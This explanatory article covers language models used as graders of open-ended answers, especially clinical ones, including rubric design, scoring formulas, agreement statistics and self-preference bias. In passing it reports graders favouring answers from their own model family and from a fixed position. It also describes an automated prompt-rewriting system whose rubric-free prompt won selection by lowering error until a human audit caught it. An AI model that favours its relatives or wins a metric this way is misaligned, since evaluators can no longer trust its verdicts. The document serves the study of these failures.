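# Language models as graders of open-ended answers, and why a grader's own model family is left out of the comparison

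## What an automated grader is and where it is used

An automated grader is a large language model (LLM) that scores or ranks answers written by other language models. Evaluators use one when a question has no single correct answer that a program could look up. Most of the literature calls the method "LLM-as-a-judge", and *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it by its output, which can be a score, a ranking or a selection.

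In June 2026 a physician asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for looking up clinical information, "Does statin use influence cognitive decline patterns in older adults?" (lightly reworded). *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) published this question and 619 others from the same week. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) gave all 620 questions to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen line, and told each model to answer as the relevant specialist. Someone then has to judge which of the eight answers to the statin question is best.

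Ansari and colleagues had eight language models answer 620 questions and then grade the answers. They wanted to measure favouritism, so instead of using a separate ninth model as the grader, they had each of the eight mark the whole set, including its own answers. For each question, the grader saw the question and all eight answers, shuffled and without names. Each grader was told to give every answer a mark from 0 to 5 on each of five criteria (accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness), and then to rank all eight from best to worst, with no ties. Averaged over all questions and all eight graders, Claude Opus 5 came first with a mean rank of 1.89 and Qwen 3.8 27B came last with 6.99.

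The ninth model is the grader. The other eight are candidates, and together they make up the field. A model family is a line of models from one developer, such as GPT or Claude (some papers write "series"). This field has four families with two members each. A reference label is a verdict that evaluators take as correct, whether it comes from a program, an answer key or human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compares the verdicts of nine graders with ten physicians' annotations of 3,800 sets of model answers. The statin answers have no reference labels because Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review when they published.

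### Why simpler scoring breaks down

The simplest way to mark an answer is to compare it with a stored one. Exact matching gives credit only if the two strings are identical, which suits multiple-choice questions but few others. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested it on questions whose answers are a few words from a passage of text. They labelled 1,288 answers from eight models by hand and found a correlation of 0.22 between exact matching and the human verdicts, where 1 would be perfect correspondence and 0 none. Exact matching rejects answers over trivial differences. If the stored answer is "93.5", for example, "93.5%" scores zero. F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, reached a correlation of 0.40, and the best language model they tried as a grader, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85.

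Longer answers are even harder to grade by matching words. Scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text, so they require a reference text, and they give a crucial word the same weight as any other. Feng and colleagues illustrate their rating form with a question about yearly laboratory tests after weight-loss surgery and two model answers. Both answers mention thiamine, but one recommends testing it yearly for everyone, while the other recommends it only for patients with vomiting, poor intake or another risk factor. That difference matters to a physician but barely affects a count of shared words.

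Scores such as BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore are less useful when a good answer can be worded in many ways. On medical reasoning, *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations between −0.17 and 0.45 for BLEU, ROUGE-L and similar scores against experts' marks. But in *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, overlap scores correlated above 0.85 with human verdicts once averaged for each system, probably because so many of the answers were names. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meanings as well as strings, also did fairly well on short medical answers in *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026). Its correlation with human verdicts across models was 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a language-model grader.

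Human experts can read for meaning, and evaluators still treat their verdicts as the standard, but expert ratings are hard to collect in large numbers. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians to get ratings for Feng and colleagues. Of these, 214 responded and 149 finished, and they produced 1,156 comparisons of two answers, fewer than two per question. Comparing every pair among eight models would take 28 comparisons per question, or 17,360 in all. At the median of about two minutes per rating, that is roughly 600 hours of specialists' time, and the work would have to be repeated for the next round of model releases. Ansari and colleagues call human review on this scale untenable, and RAND, the research institute, names the cost and slowness of expert grading as the constraint on evaluating language models at scale.

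*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) addressed the same problem for general chatbots and gave the method its name. The paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories. One question asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A program can check the letter A but not whether the post is engaging, so Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers. They compared its verdicts with about 3,000 votes from experts and another 3,000 from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

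That figure overstates the agreement somewhat, because even random verdicts sometimes match. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), raw agreement of 80 to 85% on MT-Bench's three-way verdicts corresponds to about 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This moderate agreement was still good enough, and the method cheap enough, for it to become popular.

### Three ways of asking

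A grader's output depends on what the evaluator asks for. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares three formats: choosing between two answers, giving a single answer a number, and checking an answer against a list of yes/no criteria.

In a pairwise comparison, the grader receives a question with two answers and returns a preference. Zheng and colleagues asked the grader to choose the better answer or declare a tie. Feng and colleagues, who gave language models the same comparisons as their physicians, had the grader return one of five labels for each of five criteria, from "Answer A is much better" to "Answer B is much better", in a format that software can read. Many graders favour whichever answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the positions swapped and counted a win only if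 the same answer won both times. Comparing every pair of eight candidates this way takes 56 requests per question, and the number of requests grows with the square of the number of candidates.

Direct assessment takes fewer requests than pairwise comparison. The grader receives one answer and returns a number, such as 4 out of 5, so eight candidates need eight requests, and another can be added later without regrading the rest. But the scores are coarse, so two answers of slightly different quality may both get a 4. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute marks to shift more than pairwise preferences when the grader changes. In the statin case, the grader sees all eight answers at once and returns both marks and a ranking. The candidates look closer together in the marks than in the ranking. Qwen 3.8 27B was last in mean rank by a clear margin but still averaged 16.4 out of 25 points.

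With yes/no criteria, someone writes down what a good answer should contain or avoid, and the grader decides separately whether each criterion is met. For the surgery question, one criterion might be that the answer names vitamin B12 among the yearly tests. Another might be that it tells patients they can stop testing after a few years, which would count against it. A formula then turns the verdicts into a score. HealthBench, a widely used medical benchmark, has 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to check 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries on its search pages, against 41,180 criteria, with a separate request for each criterion.

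Evaluators disagree about which form is best. Pombal and colleagues point out that yes/no criteria avoid both the ordering problem of pairwise comparison and the calibration problem of numeric marks, and let anyone see where an answer lost points. Feng and colleagues object that a fixed rubric assumes in advance what makes an answer good, and they cite evidence that head-to-head comparison is more accurate in expert fields. Even so, pairwise comparison is uncommon in medicine, where *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that 42 of 49 studies scored answers one at a time and 7 compared pairs.

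### Why the grader is usually a frontier model

Any language model can grade answers, but evaluators tend to use a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time. One reason is that its verdicts are less affected by the order of the answers or by padding. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. When they padded answers with a reworded copy of a list the answer already contained, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

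The other reason is that a grader may lack the knowledge to detect an error, and open-ended questions often have no reference answer to help it. In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the grader correlated 0.68 to 0.87 with experts when the prompt included a reference answer and only 0.01 to 0.27 when it did not, which is no better than counting words. In Zheng and colleagues' test on ten mathematics questions, even GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 3 when the prompt included a reference solution.

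Pombal and colleagues measured how much a stronger grader helps. They took programming problems, turned each hidden test of the code into a yes/no criterion, and had twelve graders predict whether a candidate's program would pass. They then ran the tests to get the reference labels. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 95%, against 46% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model with downloadable weights. On simple formatting instructions, such as a ban on commas, the gap nearly disappeared. Gemma 3 4B scored 89%, close to GPT-5's 91% and above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 84%. So a frontier grader is worth its cost mainly when answers are hard to check, as answers to a clinician's questions usually are.

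Choosing a grader is difficult because the strongest ones come from the developers whose models the evaluator wants to compare. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence. In a parallel run, the team used the first three of these models as graders. The ninth model in the statin case has the same problem. If it comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, two of the eight candidates are its relatives, and any extra credit it gives their answers skews the ranking. The evaluator could choose a weaker grader from a developer with no model in the comparison and accept more mistakes, or keep the strong grader and drop its relatives. The second option, called same-family exclusion here, leaves six candidates and gives no result for the other two.

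### How widely evaluators use graders

Benchmark designers were slow to adopt language-model graders. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching, 17.1% used a language-model grader and 13.0% used human ratings. Only 3.1% used a language-model grader alone.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a review of published work, describes graders as the dominant way to evaluate many text-generation tasks. A keyword search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, found 650 papers on such graders as of November 2025. The count is approximate because the search matched words in titles and abstracts. Many of the 33 papers that the review examined closely relied on a single grader.

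The use of automated graders has grown quickly in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies that used a grader on clinical or health tasks: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The graders in these studies mark diagnoses, summaries of patient records, counselling conversations and explanations written for patients. OpenAI's models served as graders in 67.2% of the studies, Google's in 26.1% and Anthropic's in 20.1%; some studies used models from more than one developer. The smaller MedJUDGE review, by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, covered 49 studies. In 27 of them, every grader was a GPT model, and 36 did not report testing the grader for any kind of bias.

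## Scoring rubrics and how verdicts become a score

An answer to the statin question goes through several steps before it counts towards a leaderboard. Ansari and colleagues put it into a prompt with the question, the seven competing answers and a rubric (the written scoring criteria). The prompt told the grader to act as an expert US physician and not to guess which model had written which answer. The grader replied with 40 marks, five for each answer, and a ranking. Software then found the marks in the reply (parsing), combined each answer's five marks into one score (aggregation) and averaged the scores over all questions. The evaluator makes choices at every step, and many of them change the final score.

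Even parsing can go wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which a model repeatedly rewrote a grader's prompt to improve it. One version replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The grader then wrote text without any of the expected fields, and the parsing software silently recorded a 3 for every dimension. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because the human marks happened to be closer to 3 than to the original grader's many 4s and 5s, so the automatic selection step chose the prompt with no rubric. Only a human audit caught the mistake. To avoid unreadable replies, evaluators can make the grader fill in a fixed template, as *GIM* (2026) does, and repeat any request that fails.

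### Fixed dimensions

One kind of rubric applies the same dimensions to every question. Ansari and colleagues adapted theirs from the form Feng and colleagues' physicians used to rate answers. The grader answers a question for each dimension, such as how authoritative the supporting material is for source quality, or how easy the response is to verify for verifiability.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used six dimensions for general questions and summaries. Human raters and graders marked 5,364 answers with the same rubric. The two sets of dimensions overlap only in part:

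| What the grader assesses | Ansari and colleagues | Spiliopoulou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Accuracy (0–5) | Logical correctness (3-point scale) |
| Usefulness | Clinical utility (0–5) | Helpfulness (7-point scale) |
| Coverage | Completeness (0–5) | Completeness (5-point scale) |
| Quality of the sources | Source quality (0–5) | – |
| Ease of checking | Verifiability (0–5) | – |
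| Flow of the reasoning | – | Logical robustness (5-point scale) |
| Absence of irrelevant content | – | Conciseness (5-point scale) |
| Fidelity to the text supplied | – | Faithfulness (5-point scale) |

The choice of dimensions determines what can earn or lose marks. An answer loses marks for poor references only under the medical rubric, and for long-windedness only under the general rubric. In Ansari and colleagues' data, longer answers tended to get higher marks.

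*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses marks from 0 to 5 because earlier work found that graders and humans agree best on that scale. The numbers assigned to a rubric's levels can also influence a grader. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed these numbers, kept the levels' descriptions the same, and converted the resulting marks back to the original scale. A grader that followed only the descriptions would give the same marks both times, apart from random variation between identical requests, but the graders' marks often differed by more than that. GPT-4o mini had the largest drop in agreement of any grader on three of the datasets.

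Graders also often miss the exact level. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics and tests it on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels. On four graded scales, including helpfulness and naturalness, Gemini 3 Flash chose the reference level in 38 to 58% of cases and came within one level in 85 to 93%. On factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, it was correct in 87% of cases. Exact agreement is higher there partly because a guess between two options is more likely to be right than a guess among several.

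### Criteria written for each question

The other kind of rubric has different criteria for every question, as in OpenAI's HealthBench (2025). According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language-model pipeline generated most of HealthBench's conversations. The developers filtered these for relevance, realism and consistency, and physicians then wrote an average of about ten criteria for each. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10, and a negative weight marks something a good answer should avoid.

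HealthBench also has something like fixed dimensions, but it uses them to sort criteria after the fact. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes (accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following), so evaluators can report a separate score for each axis. Most criteria are specific to one conversation, but 34 consensus criteria apply across 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations. Several physicians validated these criteria, which cover critical behaviour such as sending an emergency to hospital.

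Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from a test of their own company's clinical assistant. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and has falling blood pressure. An answer earns 10 points if it says to call for emergency help within the first two sentences, 7 if it mentions giving fluids, and 8 if it gives a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it never says to call for emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not say to call for help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3.

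To turn points into a score, HealthBench divides them by the highest total an answer could reach:

**score = sum of the weights of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive weights**

The negative weights appear only in the top line. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one therefore scores 100%. The question about yearly tests after weight-loss surgery can serve as an example, with invented criteria and weights:

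| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names vitamin B12 among the yearly tests | +8 | met | 8 |
| Names iron among the yearly tests | +5 | unmet | 0 |
| Limits thiamine testing to patients with a risk factor | +3 | met | 3 |
| Says that patients can stop testing after a few years | −6 | met | −6 |

The answer scores 5 out of a possible 16 points, or 31%. Now suppose it says patients "may need fewer tests" after a few years. Graders might disagree about whether that counts as telling them to stop. If the grader marks the last criterion as unmet, the answer scores 11 out of 16, or 69%, so one borderline verdict more than doubles the score.

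One such mistake changes a benchmark's average over 5,000 conversations by less than a hundredth of a point. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, but they add up if they always favour the same candidate. If a grader wrongly waived a penalty of this size for one model in a tenth of the conversations, that model's average would rise by 3.75 points.

Each conversation counts equally in the average, however many criteria it has. Evaluators differ on how to treat negative scores, such as the haemophilia answer's −12% (−3 out of a possible 25 points). *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows HealthBench's official protocol, keeps such scores and limits only the final average to between 0 and 100%. *InclusionMed* (2026) does the same for HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, after adjusting each grade for the length of the answer.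 The scoring code printed by Ravichandran and colleagues raises every negative score to zero before averaging. For two answers at −12% and 60%, the average is 24% under the first method and 30% under the second. Raising negative scores to zero can never lower a model's average, so results from the two methods are not comparable. Ravichandran and colleagues compare their own product's score with published scores for other models, and if they ran the code as printed, the comparison favours their product.

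*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives all criteria within a dimension equal weight. In three of its five dimensions, an answer gets full credit for meeting a criterion, half for partly meeting it where the criterion allows, nothing for leaving the point out, and minus half for getting it wrong. One answer met one of seven criteria, partly met three and left out three, so it scored 35.71 out of 100. Under this formula an answer can lose points on any criterion, whereas HealthBench deducts points for a mistake only if a physician foresaw it and wrote a negative criterion.

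*Autorubric* also lets a grader reply that it cannot assess a criterion, and the evaluator chooses how to handle that reply. Skipping the criterion removes its weight from the denominator of the score. In the surgery example, skipping the iron criterion would raise the same answer's score from 5/16 (31%) to 5/11 (45%).

### One criterion at a time or all together

An evaluator with ten criteria can send ten requests with one criterion each, or one request with all ten. *Autorubric* sends separate requests by default, because a grader that reads several criteria together may confuse them.

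Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, later tested both ways on nine sets of answers with human labels. Three inexpensive graders, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged the same 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion, once separately and once with the whole rubric in view. This gave 27 comparisons of accuracy, one for each grader on each set. In 16, the two ways were within five points of each other; seven were inconclusive, and four showed a clear difference. With the whole rubric, Luna and Gemini each gained about six points on essays by learners of English, but Luna lost 5.3 points on long answers to general questions and Gemini lost 4.5 on replies from chatbots. On HealthBench, accuracy changed by about half a point at most.

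Individual verdicts were less stable than these averages. The graders changed 12 to 24% of their verdicts when asked about each criterion separately instead of the whole rubric at once. Much of this was random, because repeating the whole-rubric requests changed 7 to 14%. Grading criteria separately took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the grader writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way.

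Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, found instead that graders are more accurate when they judge one criterion at a time. Their test contains 3,486 yes/no verdicts on whether an answer follows its instructions, but the way they chose the items favours this result. They first had four models judge whole checklists and kept only the criteria on which the four disagreed, so at least one model had made a mistake on every item while judging the whole list. The reference labels also came from models that judged the disputed criteria again in a more focused way, although human annotators agreed with a sample of these labels 85% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison is better evidence for ordinary use because it used human labels and did not select items this way. It suggests that judging criteria separately or together makes little difference to accuracy on average.

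### Reasons and weights

Most evaluators want the grader to explain its verdicts. A language model writes its reply from left to right, so its written reasons can affect the verdict only if they come first. Pan and colleagues therefore asked for the reasons first, and found that explicit reasoning made graders more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the evidence for this as mixed, and *Autorubric* lets users set the amount of reasoning. The order probably matters less for recent models that reason before writing their reply. *Autorubric* requires an explanation for every verdict so that people can check it, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that the explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact.

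HealthBench does not show the grader the weights, as Pombal and colleagues note. The grader decides only whether the answer meets a criterion, and the formula then applies the weight. If the grader were shown that a criterion carried −10 points, it might be less likely to mark that criterion as met in an otherwise good answer. Hiding the weight prevents this, though a grader can still infer that a criterion about missing an emergency matters more than one about tone.

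### Averaging the dimensions or ranking overall

With fixed dimensions, the evaluator can average the marks or ask the grader for one overall verdict. Ansari and colleagues did both, and told the grader that the ranking did not have to follow the marks. Across all questions and graders, the two methods put the eight models in the same order. The rubric also made little difference to the ranking. When the graders ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without any dimensions, they preferred the same answer as before in 91.5% of pairs and chose the same winner 87.1% of the time. All eight answers kept the same order in only 16.1% of cases, since answers of similar quality easily change places.

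The order of models on a leaderboard depends on how the evaluator summarises the rankings. Gemini 3.7 Flash places above GPT-5.6 Sol by average rank (3.92 against 4.30), but below it by how often each came first (1.3% of rankings against 8.3%).

A grader's overall verdict depends on how much weight it gives each quality. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 21 graders and 50,013 pairs of answers. The graders chose a winner for each pair and, separately, compared the two answers on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two graders chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that the study counted. In one case, 19 graders compared two home-workout plans. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view on insightfulness rated the first more insightful. They split 8 to 11 on the winner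 because they disagreed about which quality should count for more.

Averaging fixed dimensions makes this decision visible, because anyone can see that accuracy counts for a fifth of the total and can change that weight. Cao and colleagues kept the graders' attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to reference labels, which raised agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. New weights cannot settle every dispute, because graders also disagree about the attributes themselves. When they chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy, the attribute on which disagreement matters most for a clinical question.

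### Do graders score each dimension separately?

Scoring five dimensions is useful only if the marks carry different information. If a grader forms one overall impression of an answer and lets it influence every mark, the total is mostly that impression counted five times. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human raters since 1920.

Good answers tend to be good in several respects, so a high correlation between the marks does not prove a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used twelve graders from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen to mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each grader marked five competencies in a single reply. To separate a halo effect from real differences in quality, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each mark from the essay's quality, the grader's severity and the competency's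 difficulty, then measured how strongly the unexplained parts of the five marks correlated with each other. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

Graders do show a halo effect, but there is no good evidence that theirs is worse than people's. These figures at first suggested that graders show as much halo as trained humans or more, but the human figures came from different essays with different scales. When Sunkavalli had the graders mark the same English essays as the human raters, on the same traits, the graders showed less halo. On one set of essays, the graders' median was 0.19 and the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the graders' median was 0.37 and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. However, the human figures had been much lower, between 0 and 0.26, when he calculated them without the graders. The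 measure is evidently sensitive to the method, and Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved.

When Sunkavalli asked six of the cheaper graders to mark each competency in a separate request, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six graders improved. He added this exploratory test after the main study, but the effect is large.

Surprisingly, then, separate requests did not make Rao and Callison-Burch's graders more accurate, and two of them did better on essays when given the whole rubric at once. This may be because the human labels also contain a halo effect. A grader whose marks all lean the same way may match such labels better than one that judges each dimension separately. If so, the extra requests are worth making when the evaluator wants to report each dimension, but less so when only the total matters.

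Weak graders can fail more crudely, by reducing a rubric's two dimensions to one. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had 26 graders mark essays from the Thai bar exam, with a rubric that covers both the final answer and the legal reasoning. One small model gave a high mark whenever the final answer was correct, however poor the reasoning. Another based its mark on whether the reasoning contained the decisive citation, even if the final answer was right.

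Ansari and colleagues asked for all five marks on all eight answers in a single reply, which could easily produce a halo effect. A grader's preference for an answer's style, for example, could raise its marks for accuracy and source quality. A total of 23 out of 25 is therefore weaker evidence than five independent marks would be.

### Who writes the criteria

Fixed dimensions take little work to write, and evaluators often borrow them, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did from earlier research. Criteria for individual questions take far more work and usually require experts. Physicians wrote the criteria in HealthBench, and experienced AI researchers wrote the 931 criteria in ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions that Rao and Callison-Burch used to test *Autorubric*.

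Criteria are easier to grade when they follow the writing guidelines in *GIM*, which say that each criterion should be clear, test exactly one thing, be possible to judge as met or unmet, and not depend on other criteria. "Names vitamin B12 and iron" tests two things, so an answer that names only one of them has no correct verdict. Some subjects are difficult to grade even when the criteria are well worded. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), graders and humans disagreed slightly more often on criteria about citations and about combining information from several sources. They disagreed less on criteria that the benchmark marks as mandatory.

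Experts can also write criteria that are wrong or open to dispute. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines. It set aside 150 that were not about medicine, such as those on formatting. Of the other 985, guidelines supported 881 (89%), did not address 67, and acknowledged a lack of evidence or consensus on 9. The remaining 28 contradicted a guideline, so even a grader that applied them perfectly would penalise answers for following it. A language model did most of this checking, with manual verification, so the figures are approximate.

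Having a model draft the criteria saves most of the experts' time and makes it practical to write new ones for every question. However, the criteria can then cover only what the drafting model has learned. If it has not learned that a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease, it will not write a criterion about the danger, and answers that omit the warning will not lose points. *RubricRAG* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by retrieving relevant expert knowledge for the model to use when drafting.

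A rubric drafted by a model can also favour some candidates over others. The model will tend to list the points it would have made, so answers from that model or its relatives may match the rubric unusually well. A grader from an unrelated family would not correct this, because it would apply the same criteria. Evaluators who leave out the grader's family for fairness would have the same reason to leave out the family of the model that wrote the rubric. Alternatively, experts can review the draft before anyone uses it, but they need to look for missing criteria as well as wrong ones.

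## Judging the grader when there are no correct labels

Even with a well-written rubric, a grader can give the wrong verdict. If the ninth model ranks Claude Opus 5's answer to the statin question first, evaluators have no correct ranking to check that against. They have to test the grader indirectly, by comparing it with experts or other graders, trying it on questions whose answers a program can check, or planting mistakes for it to find.

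### Reliability and validity

A grader is reliable if it gives the same verdict when given the same prompt again, and valid if its verdicts reflect what the evaluator wants to measure. A grader that always chose the first of two answers would be perfectly reliable, but its verdicts would not depend on the quality of the answers.

A grader can be consistent without being accurate. *Reliability without Validity* measured how consistently 16 graders repeated their verdicts on MT-Bench, and Qwen 3 8B, a small model with downloadable weights, came first with 0.992, where 1 is perfect. Yet answers in one of the two positions won about 69% of its comparisons, although every pair appeared in both orders. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct verdicts, its agreement with those verdicts, corrected for chance, was only 0.29 out of a possible 1.

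The graders were highly consistent partly because they ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model nearly always choose its most likely next word. According to earlier research cited in the same paper, graders repeat more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

Reliability is still worth checking, because a grader that gives the same answer a 2 and then a 4 must be wrong at least once. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes checking reliability first, since this requires no human labels. The evaluator rewords the prompt and sees whether the marks stay stable. Only a grader that passes is then compared with humans.

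### Agreement with experts on a sample

The most direct substitute for a full set of labels is a small set. Experts judge some of the answers, and the evaluator counts how often the grader agrees with them. The usual way to correct this figure for chance is Cohen's kappa:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose an expert and a grader each decide whether answers meet 100 criteria, with these invented results:

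| | Expert: met | Expert: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Grader: unmet | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The grader and the expert agree on 80 of 100 criteria, with both marking 65 as "met" and 15 as "unmet". If the grader had assigned its 80 "met" verdicts at random, both would be expected to say "met" on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of criteria and "unmet" on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so chance agreement is 62%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 0.47. A grader that marked every criterion as "met" would agree with this expert 70% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

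*MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, reports 96.2% agreement between its grader and human raters. Chance agreement was 57.6%, which gives a kappa of 0.91.

The raw agreement of about 85% for MT-Bench leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie. With chance agreement of about a third, 85% would give a kappa of 0.78. The published kappa of 0.48, mentioned earlier, is probably so much lower because it includes the ties, so correcting for chance agreement does not explain the whole gap between 85% and 0.48.

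A grader can also agree with humans for the wrong reasons. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors on only the surface form of the answers. These predictors reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, and between 55% and 67% of the labels across five public test sets overall. A grader that responded mostly to length and layout could therefore agree with people fairly often.

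### Experts disagree too

Experts also disagree, so their verdicts are not a fixed standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether the same answer met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict or lenient physicians were overall explain little of this, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. The odds of a split more than doubled when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but did not rise when the medicine itself was uncertain. Evaluators could therefore avoid some disagreement by writing clearer questions, although missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3%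 of the variation.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapted part of HealthBench for Japan, found similar disagreement. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, a kappa of 0.51. A grader with a kappa of 0.5 against one physician may be doing about as well as a second physician would.

Many evaluators compare the grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. On the factual checks in *MKA*, such as computed values and required fields, experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, so the grader's 96.2% agreement was slightly below theirs. Agreement is much lower when experts judge the quality of a whole piece of work. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from various occupations, experts chose the same deliverable 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. In *Frontier AI performance across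 the business disciplines* (2026), two experts' scores were within ten percentage points of each other in 46.7% of cases, while the grader's and an expert's scores were that close in 40%.

The rate at which experts agree with each other is a useful benchmark for a grader, but a grader can exceed it. If two physicians judge each case and disagree on 22.5% of them, a grader that matched every shared verdict would also match one of the two physicians in each disagreement. It would agree with about 89% of the individual verdicts (77.5% + 11.25%). So a grader that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other can still make avoidable mistakes.

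Pass marks based on expert agreement can also be too easy to meet. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged answers to 159 questions. The benchmark scores each physician against a reference based on the other two, and scores the grader in a similar way. The score is macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. The grader passes if its score is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. A smaller sample widens the interval, which makes the second condition easier to meet.

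All 159 answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The sample can therefore show whether the grader applies the criteria roughly as physicians do, but not whether it treats DeepSeek's answers differently from other models' answers. To detect favouritism, experts would have to label enough answers from every candidate to compare the grader's errors between candidates. Dividing 159 labelled answers among the eight candidates in the statin case would leave about 20 each.

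### Agreement between graders

Comparing graders with each other costs much less than collecting correct labels. If several models from different developers give the same verdict, it seems likely to be right, but less so if those models tend to make the same mistakes.

If two graders each give the right yes/no verdict 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. They therefore agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 ÷ 68). If they always make the same mistakes, they agree in every case but are still right only 80% of the time. The pair with shared mistakes looks better when judged by agreement, even though its second grader adds no information.

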